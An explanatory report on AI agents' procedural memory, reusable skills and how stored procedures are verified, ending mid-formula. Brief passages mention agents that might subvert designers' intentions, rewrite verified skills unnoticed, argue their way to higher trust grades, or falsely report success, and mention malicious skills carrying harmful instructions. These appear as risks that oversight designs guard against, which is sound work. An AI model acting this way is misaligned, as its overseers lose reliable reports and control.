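# Procedural memory and verified tools: how AI agents turn repeated reasoning into reusable procedures, and how these are checked

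## What an AI agent keeps from one task to the next

An AI agent's procedural memory is its store of methods that it can look up and follow when it does a kind of task, instead of working them out again. The term comes from psychology, where it means memory for skills such as riding a bicycle, as opposed to memory for facts or events. A stored method may be written instructions, a program, or a folder containing both. A program that the agent can call by name is a tool, and a verified tool is one that has passed a stated check of a stated property. Most of the research is very recent. Of the 124 papers that Li (2026) gathered in *Dynamic Agent Skills* up to the end of May 2026, 103 came out in 2026 and only two in 2023.

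### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text, so developers connect it to software that can act on its output. The model reads a description of the situation and writes an action, such as a database query or a call to a payment system. The software carries out the action, converts the result into text and adds it to what the model reads next. The model then chooses another action, and the loop continues until the task ends.

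That surrounding software, called the harness, runs the loop, holds the tools and files, and supplies the instructions that open each session. Some companies now offer much of a harness ready-made. InfoQ's *OpenAI Extends the Responses API to Serve as a Foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programming interface now includes an execution loop, a command shell, a hosted workspace, a way to compact long contexts, and reusable skills.

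A model's output depends on its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). During a task it fills up with the instructions, the request, and the actions and results so far. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless", meaning they keep no information between calls. The harness therefore sends the growing record back to the model at every step of a task. When the task ends, an ordinary harness discards the record.

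Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. On Monday a customer wants her money back for a lamp that arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, searches for the refund policy, and works out that the lamp arrived nine days ago, within the 30-day limit. It tries to refund the full price to the customer's bank card and gets an error, because she paid part of the price with a gift card. It then splits the refund, which the payment system accepts. On Tuesday another customer wants to return a kettle, also bought partly with a gift card. The agent starts from the same weights and the same opening instructions, so it searches for the policy again and may well run into the same error. In *Learning by Doing*, a paper from the memory-software company Zep AI, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that for deployed agents generally, a successful run does not change the next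 one. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that resetting an agent between tasks keeps safety reasoning simple, because a designer can judge the agent by its current prompt and tool calls. If stored material can influence later tasks, the designer also has to ask where it came from and whether it still applies.

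An agent's work on one task can affect a later task only if someone retrains the model or the harness saves something and puts it into the later task's context window. The least processed record the harness can save is a trace, which contains the actions, observations and outcome of one attempt. In Zep's system, a trace also includes a grade for how well the outcome is known, from the agent's own report up to confirmation by an outside system, but leaves out the model's hidden reasoning.

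### Facts, episodes and procedures

The usual names for what an agent can save come from the study of human memory. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving separated semantic memory, which holds general facts, from episodic memory, which holds particular events. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, who studied people with amnesia, distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. The best-known case behind this idea is the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgery on both temporal lobes. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* describes how the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done the task before.

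Psychologists dispute what such cases prove. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes another explanation, in which amnesia changes the learning rate of a single memory system, so no separate procedural system is needed. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that H.M.'s performance relied partly on factual knowledge, because he received verbal instructions each time he did the task. Agent developers can use the distinction without settling this dispute, because they can build separate memory stores whether or not the brain has them.

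Computer scientists divided memory into types long before language models. Soar, a program architecture that imitates human cognition, keeps facts, past episodes and rules for action in separate long-term memories, and it can write new rules for itself. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues applied this scheme to language agents and called it CoALA. Both also have a working memory, which holds what the agent needs for the current step.

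In the refund agent, semantic memory would hold the rule that customers have 30 days from delivery to ask for a refund. Episodic memory would hold Monday's events, including the lamp, the failed payment and the fix. Procedural memory would hold the method: fetch the order, compare the delivery date with the limit, look up how the customer paid, return each part of the money to its source, and confirm in writing. A capable model could probably reconstruct the method from the rule and the record of Monday, but it would have to do so for every request.

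In CoALA, Sumers and colleagues count both the model's weights and all of the agent's code, including the code that runs the loop, as procedural memory. They call the weights implicit and the code explicit. Chalef and colleagues use the term only for stored procedures, which specify when to use them, what steps to take, and when to stop.

The term "procedural memory" fits agents a little oddly, because human skill is often hard to put into words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a patient with severe memory loss who learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers and applied it at the same rate as healthy people, but could not state the method or cope with exceptions to it. An agent's written procedure is nearly the reverse, since anyone can read it aloud and the model has to read it afresh each time, much as H.M. had to hear his instructions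 again. A skill stored in a model's weights is closer to the patient's. A reviewer can check written instructions line by line, but has to examine a skill in the weights mostly by watching what the model does.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA for distinguishing facts from episodes without giving them different rules for updating. A fact should remain until better evidence replaces it, whereas an episode should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit. Procedures make the problem harder because they often contain facts. If the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days, someone can correct the rule in semantic memory and still leave the old "30" in the second step of the procedure.

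Writing to procedural memory is also "significantly riskier" than writing to the other stores, according to Sumers and colleagues, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. A garbled record of Monday might confuse the refund agent, but a faulty refund program could pay out money by mistake.

### The forms a procedure can take

Researchers have treated procedural memory less explicitly than other kinds of memory, according to *Procedural Graphs* (2026). Much of it stays in the model's weights or is scattered across prompt templates, scripts and skill libraries. Li finds the word "skill" applied to six structurally different things. Four forms matter most for reuse.

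Written instructions describe the steps in ordinary language, and the model interprets them each time. A program carries out the steps itself when the agent calls it with an input such as an order number. A workflow graph shows the steps as points, joined by arrows that show which step may follow which. *Procedural Graphs* stores procedures in roughly this way, as transitions between actions that depend on the current state. A trained adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a model and train on examples of the task, without changing the model's own weights.

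| Form | Can a machine run it? | Can a person read it? | Can someone edit it without retraining? | Can another model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | No, a model has to interpret them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its harness can run the same code |
| Workflow graph | Only with software that follows the arrows | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its harness can read the graph |
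| Trained adapter | Only through a compatible base model | No | No | No |

The answers for instructions, programs and adapters follow Li's comparison of published systems. That comparison has no separate entry for workflow graphs. The closest is a skill graph in a structured text format, which is marked as readable, editable and portable but not executable. "Yes" in the last column means only that another model can take in the procedure, and a weaker model may still follow it badly.

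Instructions and programs have complementary weaknesses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* that having a model sort a list token by token costs far more than running a sorting program, and that code gives the same result each time. A program is less useful in cases its author didn't foresee, such as when a customer writes that a neighbour took in the parcel and gave it back a month later. Written instructions let the model deal with such a case, but they also let it handle an ordinary one differently from the day before. Many procedures combine the two, with instructions for the judgment and a program for the arithmetic.

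### Borderline cases

A procedure is a stored method for a class of tasks. Jiang and colleagues give a stricter definition of a skill, as four components:

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

*C* is the applicability condition, which takes the agent's observations and goal and returns yes or no. The policy *π* maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. *T* is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. *R* is the interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and the form of the output. Jiang and colleagues justify each component by what fails without it. Without *C*, the skill cannot be selected for the right situations; without *π*, it is only a label; without *T*, whatever called it cannot determine when to resume; and without *R*, nothing can call it.

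A saved transcript of Monday's refund fails this test. It records a single episode, with one customer's name and order number, and doesn't show which steps mattered. Chalef and colleagues add that transcripts are long and may contain data that a later user must not see. An agent can use a transcript as raw material for a procedure. It can also learn from the transcript by reading it as a worked example, but then the model has to work out the method again on each reading.

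A cached answer stores a result but not the method that produced it. If the harness saves "order 4417: refund approved", it can return that line when someone asks about order 4417 again, but it can't use it to answer a question about order 4418. Even a large table of saved answers covers only the questions already in it. A program that computes the answer from the order date does contain the method, so it can handle new orders, although for any single order the customer could not tell whether the answer was computed or looked up.

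General tips are harder to classify. "Check for gift cards before issuing a refund" applies to a whole class of tasks and comes from experience, and Li counts such lessons as skills in the survey. But the tip does not meet Jiang and colleagues' definition, because it covers only one step and has no end point. Their stricter definition is more useful for checking whether a procedure is correct, because one can run a complete refund method and see whether the right sum arrives, while a tip has no outcome of its own to check.

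Fine-tuned weights, which further training has adjusted to a task, hold a method in some sense, and Sumers and colleagues classify them as procedural memory. But the method is not written down. According to Chalef and colleagues, this means that each change to the process needs another round of training, the result works with only one model, and people find it hard to inspect or undo. An adapter is a partial exception, because it is a separate file that a harness can load for refunds and remove afterwards. When training spreads the change through the whole model, there is no separate item to retrieve, test or delete.

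### The Agent Skills format

Agent Skills is the most widely used format for packaging procedures. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on December 18, 2025. On October 22, 2026, the company gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that by then more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, had adopted the format, and that people had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times.

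A skill in this format is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the file to open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and other resources such as templates. A refund skill might have the five-step method in SKILL.md, the full returns policy in a reference file, and a script that works out how to split the money.

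The harness loads all this in stages to save space in the context window. At startup it loads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each, so an agent with fifty skills begins with roughly 5,000 tokens of descriptions. When a request matches a description, the model reads all of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if the task requires them, so the agent never loads the full returns policy for a customer whose case is routine. Scripts save even more space, because the harness can run one and pass only its output to the model, as Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation explains.

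A skill in the common format may not work everywhere. According to the same documentation, skills do not carry over automatically even between Anthropic's own products, and those products run scripts in different environments. A refund script that contacts a payment service over the internet could run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where skills have full network access. It would fail in the container that Anthropic provides through its programming interface, because that container has no network access.

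The software developer Simon Willison read the specification the day after its release and, in *Agent Skills* (2025), called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". It requires a name and a description, which serve as part of the interface and a loose applicability condition, two of the four components described by Jiang and colleagues. It leaves the third, the policy, to free text and does not require the fourth, a stopping condition. Skill authors can include a way to check the result but don't have to. Jones presents such checks as one of the uses of a skill in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement.

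Chalef and colleagues, whose product writes skills automatically, observe that the format does not define how to learn a skill from past runs or how to verify it, and that in most deployments a person writes each skill. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust, since a malicious skill can carry harmful instructions or code. The roadmap it proposed at the donation includes security guidance for people who write and install skills. The specification comes with a validator, but it checks only the opening fields and the naming rules, so it would pass a refund skill that sets a 30-day limit for a shop whose real limit is 14 days.

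## What "verified" means, and the argument for reuse

A skill that passes the format's validator is verified in the sense that a program has checked its name and opening fields. That check doesn't show that the skill's refund limit is right, and the word "verified" alone doesn't distinguish between the two. A complete claim of verification specifies the version of the procedure, the property it has, the verifier, the range of inputs and conditions covered, and the date.

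### A claim with five parts

For example, the refund agent can call a small program, `split_refund`, with an order number. The program looks up how the customer paid and sends each amount back to its source. If a customer paid for a $60 lamp with $20 from a gift card and $40 from a bank card, $20 goes back to the gift card and $40 to the bank card. The middle column of the table gives a full record of a check on this program. The last column gives a mistake that becomes easy to make if the shop leaves out that part of the record.

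| Part | Full record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3 | In April a coding agent edits the program to make it faster. Version 4 still carries the label, although nobody has tested it. |
| Property | Each card gets back what the customer paid with it | The test may have checked only that the two sums add up to $60. A program that puts all $60 on the gift card would pass too. |
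| Verifier | 40 orders that the finance team worked out by hand | The only verifier may have been the model that wrote the program, which answered yes when someone asked if the code looked right. |
| Range | Full refunds on orders with at most one bank card and one gift card | A customer sends back one of two $30 lamps, and the program refunds both. |
| Date | March 1 | In June the payment service starts to report sums in cents, and the program reads 4,000 cents as $4,000. |

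*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a rule against the version mistake. An agent may not change a skill during a session without approval, and an approved change produces a new skill that someone has to verify. Otherwise the agent could rewrite a verified skill in place and change what "verified" means without anyone noticing. The proposal's tests also show how narrow a verified property can be. They check that a skill's effects on the outside world match a log of approved actions, so a refund skill with permission to make payments could send the wrong sum every time and still pass.

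Two verifiers can reach different verdicts on the same work. *More with Less* (2026) describes a system in which agents translate scientific programs. A simple check compiled and ran each translation and examined its output. A language model then applied a stricter check to 999 translations from this system and an older system, and rejected 117 that had passed the simple check. Of these, 31 contained placeholder code where the real computation should have been, and 28 had numerical errors. The language model may have been wrong about some of these rejections.

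Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, add that verifiers, too, need to be versioned and maintained. A careful record would therefore state which version of the 40 test orders the finance team used. The date matters even if nobody changes the procedure or its tests because, as Li notes, a skill can stay valid in form while changes in the tools or models around it make it wrong.

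### Success, tests, proof and trust

People may call a procedure verified because it worked once, it passed tests, someone proved something about it, or they trust it.

A single success shows that a procedure can work, if the agent followed it. Xia and colleagues point out that loading a skill's instructions does not show that the agent followed them, and that running a script does not show that the task succeeded. Their example is a published run in which Claude opens two instruction files for handling PDFs. The record of those steps shows only that Claude read the files.

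Even a real success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. It worked out each task from scratch on every attempt. A stored program would repeat the same steps, but new inputs can still break it.

Zep, whose service writes skills from an agent's past attempts, calculates a "trust value" for each skill from its record of use. According to Chalef and colleagues, this is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the skill's success rate, using a standard formula called the Wilson score. For a skill with *n* successful uses and no failures, the formula reduces to

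$$\text{trust value} = \frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

One success gives 0.21 and ten give 0.72. It takes 35 successes in a row to pass 0.9. A use counts towards *n* only if someone or something other than the agent has confirmed its outcome.

A test improves on a lucky success by fixing the right answer in advance. A good tester picks cases that are likely to fail, but the test still covers only those cases. A proof can cover every input that the specification allows, but only for the property in the specification. Someone could prove that the two sums from `split_refund` always add up to the price, but a program that puts the whole refund on the gift card would also satisfy that property. Proving properties of whole skills is still mostly an ambition. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), a companion to Metere's paper, aims to define what such a proof would have to establish.

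Trusting a procedure means deciding to let it act without checking it again. The shop might trust an untested program because a good colleague wrote it, or it might require a manager to approve every payment from a program that has passed all its tests. As Metere argues, a digital signature shows that someone endorsed a skill at some point, but it is no evidence of how the skill behaves. Developers still sometimes treat a signature as a reason for trust.

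### Two ways of grading verification

This account of the safeguards comes from Zep, which sells the service. Zep grades traces by what Chalef and colleagues call verification strength: none, self-reported or independent. Independent verification comes from a tool, an authorized person or an outside system such as a test suite. An agent can submit only self-reported verification. Zep determines the strength from who sends the result and ignores any strength the sender claims. Only independently verified successes can support a new skill, so the refund agent cannot turn a failed refund into a skill by reporting that it went well.

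This establishes where a verdict came from but, as Chalef and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove it true. An outside system earns the same grade whether its test is good or poor. The grades also describe attempts rather than skills, and a skill written from verified attempts can still be wrong. Zep does not run a new skill before admitting it, although customers can require evaluations and run them themselves. In one case from AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps, one version of a task concerned items that a user had liked *and* downloaded, while another concerned items that the user had liked *or* downloaded. The service kept only one of these rules in the skill. In two of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, agents did worse on that group of tasks with skills than without them.

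Metere grades the skill itself and ties each grade to what the agent may do without asking. For an "unverified" skill, a person has to approve every action that the software cannot reverse. A skill becomes "declared" when an authorized signer has read it and attests that its effects stay within a stated list, and the agent may then take the listed actions without asking. "Tested" skills have also passed a trial under attack, and "formal" ones would come with a proof. The main increase in permission therefore comes at "declared", before anyone has run a test, and depends on the signer's reputation. Metere fears that an agent could argue its way to a higher score on a sliding scale, so the grades are fixed. Zep uses a sliding scale, but an agent cannot raise a score by reporting its own success.

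### The argument for reuse

On Tuesday, when a customer returns a kettle bought partly with a gift card, the refund agent can call `split_refund` or work out the split for itself. The argument for calling the program, or for reusing any stored procedure, has five premises:

1. The procedure saves more than it costs to make, check, store and find.
2. Its check would have caught the errors that matter.
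3. The new task is of the kind the check covered.
4. Neither the procedure nor what it acts on has changed since the check.
5. If one of these is false, someone or something will notice the error and undo it before it spreads.

So the agent may use the procedure without working the method out again.

Premise 1 gives the shop a reason to reuse the procedure. If it alone is false, the shop wastes money but sends no wrong refunds. Premises 2 to 4 apply the five-part claim to the current task. Premise 2 covers the property and the verifier, premise 3 the range, and premise 4 the version and the date. If all three are true, the refund should be right in every way that matters, with no error to notice. Premise 5 is needed because nobody can be certain of the others.

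How much certainty the agent needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. Metere's permission scheme therefore separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. An action is reversible if the software can restore the earlier state by itself, as with a file change that it holds in memory until someone confirms it. Reversible actions go ahead whatever the skill's grade. Sending an email is irreversible, and a refund is too, in practice, once the customer has spent the money. In effect, the scheme lets premise 5 make up for doubts about the other premises wherever the software can guarantee an undo.

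### The case for reuse

If the agent does not reuse a procedure, a model has to work out the method each time, and models make mistakes too. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 100 programming tasks, five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 of them at least once but only 9 every time. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, fully solving 36 at least once and 15 every time. The researchers chose tasks that would be hard for such models, so a routine refund should go wrong far less often. But agents that operate ordinary computer programs are also inconsistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78% of tasks, and all ten times on about 36%.

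Fresh reasoning also gets less checking. Every time the agent works out a refund from scratch, it may arrive at a slightly different method that nobody has tested. A shop can spend a day testing a program that it will run 10,000 times, but it can't spend a day checking each refund. Metere argues that having a person approve every payment doesn't work when there are many payments, because busy people start approving everything. If they have to approve only the unusual cases, they have time to read them.

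Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, make the strongest case for reuse in *Compiled AI*. They observe that many business processes need intelligence to design but not to run repeatedly. In their system, a model writes the code once, and the code must pass checks on security, syntax, execution and accuracy. After that, ordinary software runs the process and calls a model only for narrow jobs such as reading a badly scanned invoice. Each decision traces back to a particular line of code, so a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for every later case. Jiang and colleagues make a similar argument by analogy with programming, where a tested library function is more reliable than code written on the spot.

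Trooskens and colleagues also value consistency, which they measure by giving a system the same input 1,000 times and calculating how much its output varies. Their target is zero variation. A program that wrongly puts the whole refund on the gift card every time would meet that target, so consistency helps only when the output is right.

It also changes how errors are distributed. Imagine that a fresh attempt at a refund goes wrong 2% of the time, and that there is a 2% chance that the stored program gets every refund wrong. Over 10,000 refunds, both approaches produce 200 wrong ones on average. If the errors in fresh attempts are independent, the actual number will usually fall between about 170 and 230. With the stored program it will be either none or all 10,000. But if someone notices the fault and stops the program after 100 wrong refunds, the average for the stored program drops from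 200 to 2. Much of the case for reuse therefore depends on premise 5. (Fresh attempts come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes, so the real contrast is less stark.)

### How the premises can fail unnoticed

The most general objection to reuse is that any of the premises can become false without any visible sign. According to Ding and colleagues, stored material guides an agent with an authority, scope and freshness that were set in the past and are rarely re-examined.

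The refund agent could run into this with every premise. It may go on completing refunds while the upkeep of its library takes more resources than the library saves, because nobody sees what the same work would have required without it. Errors that no test covers go undetected. `split_refund` accepts any valid order number, including one for a partial return. Its code may be unchanged since it passed the check, although the payment service has changed. Customers who receive too little will complain, but most of those who receive too much probably won't, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence for premise 5.

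A fresh attempt can also fail without anyone noticing, but it has to look at the present situation. An agent that looks up the refund policy for each customer will find the new limit the day it changes. A stored procedure saves money partly by skipping that search, which is also the step most likely to reveal that the procedure is out of date.

A defender of reuse can reply that the agent should check the premises without working the method out again. Before each call, the harness could compare the current versions of `split_refund` and the payment service with those in the record, and confirm that the order is a full refund. The finance team could review a few refunds every week. Li finds that the more capable systems already admit skills in stages, so a skill can start as tentative and later gain or lose standing. All of this takes effort, which counts against premise 1. Reuse makes sense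 only while checking the premises takes less effort than working the method out again. Comparing version numbers takes almost no time, but deciding whether an order is of the kind the original check covered is harder, because someone must first have thought of the ways orders can differ.

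## How repeated reasoning becomes a stored procedure

The argument for reuse holds only if the new task is of the kind the check covered. Which tasks count as the same kind depends largely on how the procedure's author generalised from the original task. Monday's refund involved one customer, one broken lamp and one pair of cards, and whoever turns its trace into a method has to decide which of those details matter. In most recent systems, a language model decides. The systems all differ somewhat, but between them they use eight steps, which the table applies to the refund.

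| Step | What happens to Monday's refund |
|---|---|
| Record the trace | The harness saves every action, result and error, from the order lookup to the accepted payments. |
| Select it | A verifier confirms that both cards received the right sums. |
| Cut it into sub-tasks | Checking eligibility becomes one piece, and paying the money back another. |
| Remove failed and redundant steps | The rejected attempt to send all $60 to the bank card disappears. |
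| Replace particular values by parameters | The order number becomes an input, and the program looks up the $20 and the $40. |
| Write down when to start and stop | Start once the shop has approved the refund. Stop when the payment service has confirmed both payments. |
| Merge duplicates | Tuesday's kettle leads to nearly the same method, so the library keeps one copy. |
| Index it for search | The harness files it under "refund an order paid with more than one card". |

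### Selecting and trimming traces

An agent at work has no answer key, so it needs another way to tell which attempts succeeded. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for web tasks called agent skill induction, or ASI. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and only the attempts it accepts go on to the next step. In the paper's experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the agent and the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts an attempt, the mistake in it becomes part of a template.

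Judging an attempt only as a whole also doesn't show which parts of it worked. In *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household agent that finds and picks up an egg but then fails to boil it. Successful runs can also contain mistakes that happened to cancel out. Their system, MACLA, uses a language model to cut each trace into segments, each with its own goal, and can keep a good segment from a failed run. Many of the procedures it extracts turn out to be useless. Of those MACLA later deleted, 73% had worked less than half the time, and most of these came from failed exploratory runs.

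ASI trims its traces before it generalises from them. It drops every step that caused an execution error, such as a badly formatted argument. A language model also cuts the paragraph of reasoning that the agent writes before each action to one sentence, reducing the average length from 87.9 tokens to 13.4. In the example that Wang and colleagues give the model, a long deliberation about where a shop's software might keep order histories becomes a note that the agent clicked the "SALES" link to reach them.

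Trimming makes the procedure shorter and easier to follow, but a failed step can show why a later one is needed. The rejected payment on Monday is the only evidence in the trace that the payment service won't send the full price to one card. Without it, the procedure includes the instruction to split the refund but not the reason, and a model may skip a step that has no stated reason. Zep's service keeps failed attempts for comparison. Chalef and colleagues explain that a failed attempt can support a warning, but never a step of the procedure.

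### From clicks to functions

In one task that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to search a shop's customer reviews for the word "satisfied". It clicked "Marketing" and then "All Reviews", typed "satisfied" into element 757 of the page, clicked "Search", and sent the user the answer, 2.

After the judging and trimming, ASI gives the trace to a language model with instructions to write Python functions that would help with similar tasks. The functions should have between two and five steps and take simple inputs such as strings. The model may write several functions or none. From this trace it wrote two, which in outline are:

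```
open_marketing_reviews():
    click 'Marketing'
    click 'All Reviews'

search_reviews(search_box_id, search_button_id, search_term):
    type search_term into search_box_id
    click search_button_id
```

The first function takes no inputs, because the names of both links are fixed inside it. It saves the agent a step whenever a task on this site involves reviews. It would fail at the first click on another shop's site, where the menu might read "Customer feedback". ASI writes its functions separately for each site, so its designers accepted this limit.

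In the second function, everything particular to the task has become an input. The agent can search for "disappointed" next time, and nothing in the two steps even requires the text to be a review. The element numbers matter as much as the search word. Wang and colleagues also show text skills that an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory, produced for a shopping site. Three of these type into the search box, and they give its number as 621, 565 and 473. An agent that followed one of them to the letter could end up typing into the wrong part of the page. `search_reviews` leaves the number open, so the agent has to read the current page and find the box itself. (The paper's own example of a call, `search_reviews('satisfied')`, passes only the word and leaves out both element numbers.)

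Both functions leave out the last action of the trace, sending the answer "2", because that answer would be wrong for nearly every other question. ASI then tests the new functions on the original task before adding them to the library.

The same five clicks and entries would have supported other functions. The model could have written `open_menu_page(menu, item)`, which would reach any page in the shop's menus, or it could have left 757 inside `search_reviews`, which would then break when the number changed. The model chose based on its instructions and what it already knew about websites, and its choices were mostly sensible. When Wang and colleagues tried functions from their test shop on the retailer Target's site, `search_product` still worked, but `sort_by_listings` failed because it picked an option from a drop-down menu and Target's site opens a sidebar instead.

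### Writing the program first

ASI extracts a program from a finished task, whereas Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes the program first and uses it to attempt the task (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *VOYAGER*). GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. The harness runs the program in the game and returns any error messages, and GPT-4 revises the code. If GPT-4, given a separate prompt, judges the task complete, Voyager adds the program to its library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

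Voyager doesn't need to cut up and trim a trace, because the code that succeeded is already the procedure. But no later step replaces specific values in that code with parameters. Voyager instead relies on its prompt, which tells GPT-4 to make each function generic and reusable because other functions will build on it.

Voyager also made the library searchable by meaning. GPT-3.5 writes a description of each program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and the library returns the five programs whose descriptions are closest to that suggestion and the current state of the game. GPT-4 sees these programs while it writes the next one and can call them in its code, so it builds complicated programs from simple ones. Voyager made diamond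 tools in one of three runs with the library and in none of three runs without it. This suggests that the library helps, but six runs are too few to be conclusive.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) describes LATM, a system in which a powerful, expensive model writes a Python function for a kind of request, and a cheaper model calls that function whenever a similar request arrives. The paper calls this a "functional cache" because it can serve requests that have different content but need the same computation. Zep's customers can use written skills in the same way, with a strong model solving an unfamiliar task once and cheaper models repeating it.

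### How much detail to keep

Whoever turns a trace into written instructions has to choose how far to condense it. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared giving an agent the complete traces of similar tasks, a script (a model's summary of the general method), or both. The traces came from correct solutions in the training data. The table shows how often the agent then completed household tasks from the test set of ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text.

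| Model | No memory | Script | Full traces | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.1% | 56.4% | 74.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 53.6% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 77.2% |

In Fang and colleagues' experiment, full traces beat scripts on the test tasks with all three models. With GPT-4o, scripts also did worse on the test set than on the development set (56.4% against 66.7%), while full traces did better (74.3% against 67.2%). These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that scripts generalise better to new tasks and full traces suit tasks much like the old ones. In this experiment, at least, the scripts seem to have left out details that the models could have used. The models date from 2024, and a stronger one might be able to fill in the missing details itself.

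Neither form of memory helped with everything. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, GPT-4o's score for meeting hard constraints such as a budget fell from 12.9 without memory to 5.5 with scripts and 8.3 with full traces.

Fang and colleagues also tested ways of updating the memory as the agent works. Adding every new trace helped, and so did adding only the successful ones. The best method was to revise a memory whenever an agent that followed it failed, using the failed trace to identify what was wrong.

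### When to start and when to stop

A list of steps becomes usable on its own only once it has conditions for starting and stopping. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill an activation condition, an execution procedure and a termination condition, all in ordinary language. These correspond to the first three components in Jiang and colleagues' definition. One example skill, StrategicPlanning, suits a code-guessing game such as Mastermind. It applies when a task begins and the agent has no feedback yet. The agent lists the possible answers, then makes the guess that should narrow them down most. The skill ends once the agent has seen the response to that guess.

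The termination condition matters here because the advice would be bad later in the game. An agent that kept making exploratory guesses after it had worked out the code would waste its turns.

Skill-Pro improves these conditions after each batch of games. A language model reads every trace in which the agent used the skill and attributes the result to one of the skill's three parts. For example, it might attribute a loss to an activation condition that was too broad and suggest a narrower one. The system then combines the suggestions that recur across the batch into a new version of the skill. Mi and colleagues warn that a model working from hindsight may invent instructions that have no basis in the games.

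They therefore filter new versions by means of the old traces. For each action *a* that the agent took in situation *s*, the system calculates

$$\rho = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{new skill})}{P(a \mid s, \text{old skill})}$$

which is above 1 if the new wording makes the model more likely to take that action. A new version gets a good score if it makes actions from better-than-average games more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. The formula limits how much any single action can add. Only a version with a positive score can enter the library. When Mi and colleagues removed this filter, the average result in Mastermind dropped from 0.606 to 0.453. The filter needs no new games, but for the same reason it can judge a new version only on moves that the agent has already tried.

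MACLA has to infer a procedure's preconditions from the traces. A language model infers them from what the agent observed just before a segment began, and infers the expected result from the final observations. It can mistake a coincidence for a precondition. In about a fifth of the training tasks where the agent put an object somewhere, it had cooled the object first. Forouzandeh and colleagues warn that, if asked only to put lettuce on the counter, the system might infer that the lettuce must be cold and waste four or five actions chilling it.

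Once a procedure has at least three successes and three failures, MACLA compares the two groups and tightens the preconditions. That should catch a condition whose absence makes the agent fail. It is less likely to catch the needless chilling, since the task would probably still count as a success if the lettuce on the counter were cold.

### Merging and finding procedures

A library that added a procedure for every successful task would soon fill up with near-copies. MACLA compares the embedding of each new procedure with those already in the library. If the closest match scores above 0.85, where 1 would mean identical, it merges the two and widens the existing procedure's conditions to cover both. This reduced 2,851 training runs in ALFWorld to 187 procedures. Raising the library's limit from 200 procedures to 300 didn't improve the success rate on unseen tasks, which was 90.3% with the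 lower limit and 90.1% with the higher one.

However, the AppWorld rules that differed only in "and" and "or" suggest that similar wording is a risky reason to merge. Zep's service kept only one of them, even though it uses a model to compare new skills with old ones.

When several procedures fit, MACLA chooses between them partly by their records. It counts each procedure's successes (α) and failures (β) and calculates

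$$\text{score} = r \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \cdot R \;-\; q \cdot \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \cdot C \;+\; \text{bonus}$$

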